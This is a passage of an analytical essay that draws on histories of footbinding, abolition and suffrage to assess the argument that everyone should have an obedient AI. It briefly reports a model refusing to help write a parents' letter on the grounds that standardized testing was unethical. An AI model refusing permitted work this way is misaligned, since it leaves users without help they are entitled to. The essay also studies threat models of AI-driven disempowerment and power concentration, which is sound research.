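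*Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) compares women of different ages in the 1905 census. Between 75% and 80% of women over about 30 had bound feet, compared with 55% of girls aged 11 to 15. The campaign probably persuaded many parents not to bind their daughters' feet, although other changes under Japanese rule may have contributed. The campaign had almost no effect on women whose feet were already bound, fewer than 1% of whom had removed their bindings. Removing them was painful and only partly restored the ability to walk.

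By 1915, 63% had done so. Meanwhile, Japanese companies had built a modern sugar industry, and farmers had switched much of their land from rice to sugarcane. Cane needed about five times as much work by women per acre as rice. Where the share of land planted with cane grew by one standard deviation more, the share of women who unbound their feet grew by about 19 percentage points more.

Farmers chose whether to grow cane, and those who did might have been more open to other changes too. Cheng and colleagues therefore used as an instrumental variable the railways that sugar companies built only to carry cane, and still found an effect. This works only if the companies did not build where attitudes were already changing. The government outlawed binding girls' feet in 1915, but the ban covered the whole island, so it does not easily explain why more women unbound their feet in cane-growing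 areas.

Taiwan also offers some support for Mackie. Most of its people were Hoklo, who bound their daughters' feet, but a minority were Hakka, who did not. The two groups often intermarried. Hoklo women were less likely to have bound feet where more Hakka families lived, and the rate of footbinding fell sharply once the Hakka share of the local population passed about 6%. We would expect this pattern if parents bound their daughters' feet partly to find them husbands and stopped when enough families would accept a bride with natural feet.

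So the campaign seems to have influenced whether parents bound their daughters' feet, while the new demand for labor influenced whether grown women unbound their own. Parents could easily leave a daughter's feet unbound once they thought natural feet were acceptable. Grown women had to go through a painful recovery, and many did so only when there was work for them in the fields.

### Honor as a channel

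If honor were a separate cause, opinions about what is honorable should sometimes change before power, wealth or outside pressure does. None of Appiah's cases clearly shows this. Dueling lost its prestige as the aristocracy became less dominant. Chinese officials became ashamed of footbinding after missionaries attacked it and Japan defeated China. Slavery became a national embarrassment in Britain during the American War of Independence, and campaigners then worked for decades to sustain that embarrassment.

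Honor therefore seems to be mainly a means by which other causes work, but it can still determine whether they succeed. The Manchu rulers threatened severe penalties for foot-binding in 1665, but families kept binding because small feet still earned them respect. The republican government's 1912 ban succeeded in many places, after reformers had spent years telling educated Chinese that the custom disgraced their country. Military defeat alone gave nobody a reason to leave a daughter's feet unbound, so Kang and others had to connect defeat to foot-binding, partly by arguing that women with bound feet had weak children. Davis points out that this argument seems to have been new, which counts against Appiah's claim that the moral case had stayed the same.

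The loss of honor probably helped make the rapid end of footbinding possible among educated urban families. It mattered less directly in villages that the campaigners hardly reached, where the practice lasted longer and the value of girls' work was a bigger factor.

Appiah himself sometimes describes honor more modestly. In Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he calls it "part of the social mechanism" that can lead people to act rightly. It can also lead them to do terrible things. The article mentions a disabled girl in Pakistan whose community put her to death in 1999 because her rape had supposedly dishonored it. Honor can help explain why people abandon a practice quickly, but that is no reason to expect that what they find honorable next will be better.

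## What does this history imply for giving everyone an obedient AI?

Protesters and rebels helped bring about most of the changes that people now call moral progress, but industrialists, party leaders and judges often decided when those changes came. This is a problem for the decentralist argument, which says that everyone should have an AI that obeys them because moral progress depends on contest. The history gives good reason to stop anyone from gaining the power to silence everyone else, but much less reason to think that giving each person an obedient AI would produce more moral progress.

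### The argument in four steps

1. Moral progress has come mainly from contest.
2. Contest requires many people to have the means to challenge the powerful.
3. AI that obeys each user gives those means to everyone who has it.
4. So spreading such AI widely protects moral progress.

This argument is pieced together from several writers, none of whom makes all of it. Anderson comes closest to making the first step, but she was writing about slavery and civil rights, not AI.

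Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends the third step and something like the conclusion in *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He wants every person to have an AI agent that shares that person's goals instead of the company's, within legal and safety limits. He complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. If everyone had a capable agent, he argues, people would keep each other, businesses and governments in check. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that putting the technology "in everybody's hands" was one way to both empower individuals and provide checks and balances.

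Zuckerberg also says humanity has made the most progress by putting power in people's hands. But his examples are the brothers who built an airplane, the bookbinder's apprentice who generated electricity and the kid in a garage who believed in personal computers. These examples do little to support the first step, because inventors can succeed by making something other people want, while slaves wanted freedom, which their owners were determined not to give them.

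Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a different case for spreading power in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information. They treat moral disagreement as permanent. To help people who disagree live together, they argue that different communities should shape the AI they use, that AI should keep adapting to its setting, and that many overlapping authorities should share decisions about it. They also fear that a single person, company or AI could gain overwhelming power. *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites them in arguing that a few AI companies should not decide for everyone what a good life is.

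This supports spreading power to keep the peace, which is different from saying that contest improves morals. Leibo and colleagues also do not propose an AI that simply obeys each user. Under their proposal, communities would have to respect the wider society's rules, and the company that made the underlying model would keep basic safety limits.

Letting communities shape their own AI could even make contest from below harder. Many dissidents challenge their own community first. Some Quakers condemned slavery in Barbados, for example, until other Quakers silenced them. An AI that followed that community's norms would have helped the majority. Leibo and colleagues mention the American government's enforcement of desegregation as an example of state power holding a divided society together. In that case, a central authority protected Black citizens from local majorities.

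### Who gains income and power

If economic change was the main cause of moral progress, who gains from AI matters more than whom the AI obeys. Industry strengthened the British antislavery campaign because it enriched people who disliked slavery and earned little from it. AI could likewise enrich people who object to some present injustice, or it could enrich those who profit from it.

Everyone could have an obedient AI while most of the income went to a few owners. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra computing power to those who want to pay for it. *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (Brandtzaeg, 2026) objects that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power rather than need. It adds that personal agents could create "an illusion of decentralization", because the companies that own the data centers would still decide which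 models exist and how they behave.

Figueroa and Fouka's model of the antislavery campaign can show how AI might both help and weaken a movement. A group joins if the value it places on the reform reaches a threshold, which is the income it would lose plus the cost of campaigning divided by how much its support raises the chance of success. In the earlier example, the threshold was 1 + 1/0.05 = 21. If an AI assistant cuts the cost of campaigning to 0.2, the threshold falls to 1 + 0.2/0.05 = 5, and many more groups will join. But if a group's members also lose their jobs to AI, they can no longer strike or give much money, and their support may raise the chance of success by only 1 percentage point. The threshold then returns to 1 + 0.2/0.01 = 21.

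### Whether elites still need other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need their labor, taxes and military service. The paper suggests that this dependence may give people even more influence over the state than elections, which are more visible. AI that replaced workers and soldiers would weaken this dependence.

*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI, compares this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil or AI has less reason to look after its people. The paper overstates the comparison when it says most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both governments spend a lot of oil money on public services and jobs. But such a government can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Shortly before Saudi Arabia allowed women to drive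 in 2018, it arrested several of the women who had campaigned for that right.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose, von Knebel (2026) also thinks that rulers shared power because they needed mass armies and a skilled workforce. He thinks falling inequality contributed too, by making redistribution less threatening to rulers, and he doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason. Advanced AI could remove the need for soldiers and workers, increase inequality, and make repression cheaper.

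The evidence on the vote only partly fits this. Treisman found few bargains between rulers and soldiers, and Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions nearby made reform more likely. Von Knebel excluded revolutions to study changes that rulers began or helped along, so his review was likely to give fear of revolt a smaller role. He also points out that countries with many privately owned guns are not more democratic. But strikes and riots can threaten a government too.

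The bigger problem for the decentralist argument is that contest from below often depended on elites needing the people below them. Freed people in Jamaica could refuse long hours on the plantations because the planters had no easy way to replace them. If machines could have cut the cane, the planters could have ignored the refusal. An obedient AI might help a laid-off worker write an excellent petition, but it would not give the government a new reason to consider it.

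Not every movement needed that kind of power, however. Women in many countries could not threaten the army or the economy, but they won the vote because parties wanted their support. Gay Americans could not shut down an industry either. Where elections stay free and parties compete, people whose labor nobody needs still have votes that politicians want. For them, protecting elections may matter more than having an AI agent.

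### Who leads, and whether people still meet

The elite account makes the choice of leaders, and of their advisers, more important. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, observe in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that politicians tend to choose advisers who share their worldview, then ask them how to act on it. A minister could easily use an obedient AI in the same way. If reform depends on persuading a few hundred legislators, as the end of hanging in Britain did, an AI willing to tell them they are wrong might do more good than an obedient one. But its maker would then have a lot of influence over what legislators hear, which is the danger Zuckerberg warns about.

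According to the honor account, reform requires powerful people to care what others think of them. Chinese officials turned against footbinding partly because foreigners ridiculed it. Powerful people would be harder to shame if they depended on nobody and their AI assistants only praised them.

If contact between groups drives moral progress, it matters how much time people will still spend with each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which AI companions take over the roles of coworkers, advisers, romantic partners and therapists. Brandtzaeg thinks AI could weaken ties between acquaintances by giving people advice and support they once got from neighbors and colleagues. He cites research linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness and less time with other people, though lonely people may also be more likely to use chatbots.

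Losing some casual acquaintances would probably not make people much more prejudiced, since most contact has had only small effects in experiments. Close relationships matter more, and a conservative father can still have a gay son when everyone has an AI. It would be more serious if the son talked only to an AI companion and never came out to him.

Brandtzaeg also argues that diversity requires people to meet others who resist them, disagree with them and make claims on their attention. Anderson similarly values contention because it forces powerful people to hear what they would rather ignore. An agent that obeys its user could make other people easier to ignore. For example, a tenant's agent could help her write to her landlord every day, while the landlord's agent deleted every letter.

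### Does contest have to be the main driver?

It is enough for the decentralist argument if contest was an enabling condition of moral progress, even if it was not the main cause. In the invented country where servants could not testify in court, banning their petitions would have delayed the reform even if the railways were its main cause.

The history supports this weaker premise much better. Campaigners had usually built support for change before Parliament acted against slavery, before parties took up women's suffrage, or before judges struck down bans on interracial marriage.

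But the premise is not true of every country. Britain forced Zanzibar to close its slave markets, and outside powers imposed women's suffrage in many countries. In these cases, contest in one country seems to have helped bring about a reform that a government later imposed on another. Moral progress might therefore continue if contest stayed possible in some places, even if many people elsewhere had no means to take part, though that would be unjust to them.

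The weaker premise, that contest is necessary for progress, supports only the weaker conclusion that it would be a mistake to let anyone suppress contest completely. It does not follow that giving people more powerful means of contest will produce more progress, because something else may be missing. The servants petitioned for thirty years without success before the railways came, and better petitions might not have helped.

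Recent American protests are a reason for doubt. Organizers could reach millions of people online at very little cost, yet Gethin and Pons found that all but one of the protest waves they studied had minimal effects. Cheaper communication may have helped in ways they could not measure, but it did not make protest reliably effective. AI would also help movements that, like the eugenics movement, make morals worse.

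These problems would remain even if contest from below had caused nearly all past moral progress. Contest might have worked because workers could strike or because parties needed votes, and an obedient AI gives people neither kind of leverage.

### Will past progress continue?

All versions of the argument assume that the future will resemble the past in important ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this. They ask whether most people with power would eventually reach the correct moral view and act on it, given good conditions for reflection. Some people think this is likely because humans already agree on so much and moral views have improved over the past few centuries, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think both reasons are weak.

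They argue that much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth, and that people may disagree about what to do with these once they have plenty. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may end up far apart after much more reflection.

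MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three explanations of past moral progress that would give no reason to expect more of it. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could easily have failed, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. These values may suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case they could lose their advantage once human labor has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not test these explanations against each other. The second resembles the material account, and the history of abolition suggests that it is at least partly right.

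They agree with the contest account that society reduced cruelty and discrimination against many groups because those groups spoke up for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. But they doubt that this will be enough in future. Chickens cannot organize, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future companies could also design digital minds that never complain about serving people and even enjoy it. If such minds can be wronged, training them to obey would remove the usual way of finding out that they have been.

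Contest can still help them, since people can campaign on behalf of others. Reformers ended hanging in Britain without a movement of condemned prisoners. An animal advocate with a capable AI could investigate farms and draft laws much faster than she can now. But the companies that run the farms would have capable AI too, and chickens still couldn't vote for politicians who helped them.

### How many people need power?

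Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* makes the most explicit argument for spreading power beyond a small group. It examines how many "powerholders", the people who collectively decide the future, would give the best chance of an excellent outcome. With more of them, someone would be more likely to have an important moral insight, and they could pool resources for things that everyone values a little. But one of them would also be more likely to start a disaster.

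In the essay's simplest model, most people are "easygoers" who do not care what happens to distant galaxies. A few "bodhisattvas" want to use those resources in the best way, while a few "rivals" want to use them for something incompatible. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide the resources between them, and the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share. If p is the proportion of bodhisattvas and q is the proportion of rivals, the expected value with N powerholders is

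p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The second part is the chance that there is at least one bodhisattva or rival. In the essay's example, 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The essay then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value to zero. The table shows the results if 1 person in a million is a destroyer, which is in the middle of the essay's range of guesses.

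| Powerholders | Expected share of the best outcome, no destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 100 million | 50% | Almost 0% |

Both columns give reasons against concentrating power in a tiny group, but they differ on whether to give it to everyone. Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much. After weighing several such models, the essay suggests that 10,000 to 1 million powerholders would be best, but adds that the best number is probably higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize power, and they rely on guesses about how rare each type of person is.

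These numbers also do not translate directly into numbers of AI users, because a powerholder controls some of the resources that shape the future. Eight billion people could each have an obedient AI, but very few of them might be powerholders if a handful of companies or governments could switch the AIs off.

The essay's claim about moral reflection is closer to the contest account. Powerholders who disagree can challenge each other, while a dictator may hear only from people who depend on him. Forethought estimates that most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between 10 and 100, provided they talk to each other instead of only to flattering friends and AI systems.

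The history of slavery suggests that this estimate is too low. The British House of Commons had more than 500 members in 1780, and almost none had tried to end the slave trade. All were men, most were rich, and none was a slave. The essay assumes that powerholders are as different from each other as randomly chosen people, though it says that small groups in power are usually much more alike. So the number of powerholders may matter less than whether they include the people a practice harms.

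### The case against concentrated control

None of this is evidence that a single company, government or AI would do better. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, held by some people who read drafts, that even a global dictator could bring about a very good future because he would eventually work out what was right and want to do it. They expect neither agreement about morality nor a strong desire to act on it. Even with a superintelligent adviser, a dictator might not want to hear that his values are wrong.

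The rival accounts of moral progress do not support concentrated control either. Industrialists could help the antislavery campaign because the planters did not control Parliament. Parties gave women the vote because those parties could lose elections. Judges could overrule state governments because American law divided power between them. Leaders often made the final decision in these cases, but they faced competitors or people who could overrule them.

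There are also many ways to divide power besides giving everyone an obedient AI. Leibo and colleagues would share decisions among users, developers, platforms and regulators. Brandtzaeg wants democratic institutions to decide which kinds of AI should be public goods and to hold AI companies accountable. These proposals could protect dissidents even if the AI sometimes refused users' requests.

A ruler who can grant a right without anyone's consent can usually take it away. Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies but failed in Saint-Domingue, where the former slaves had an army.
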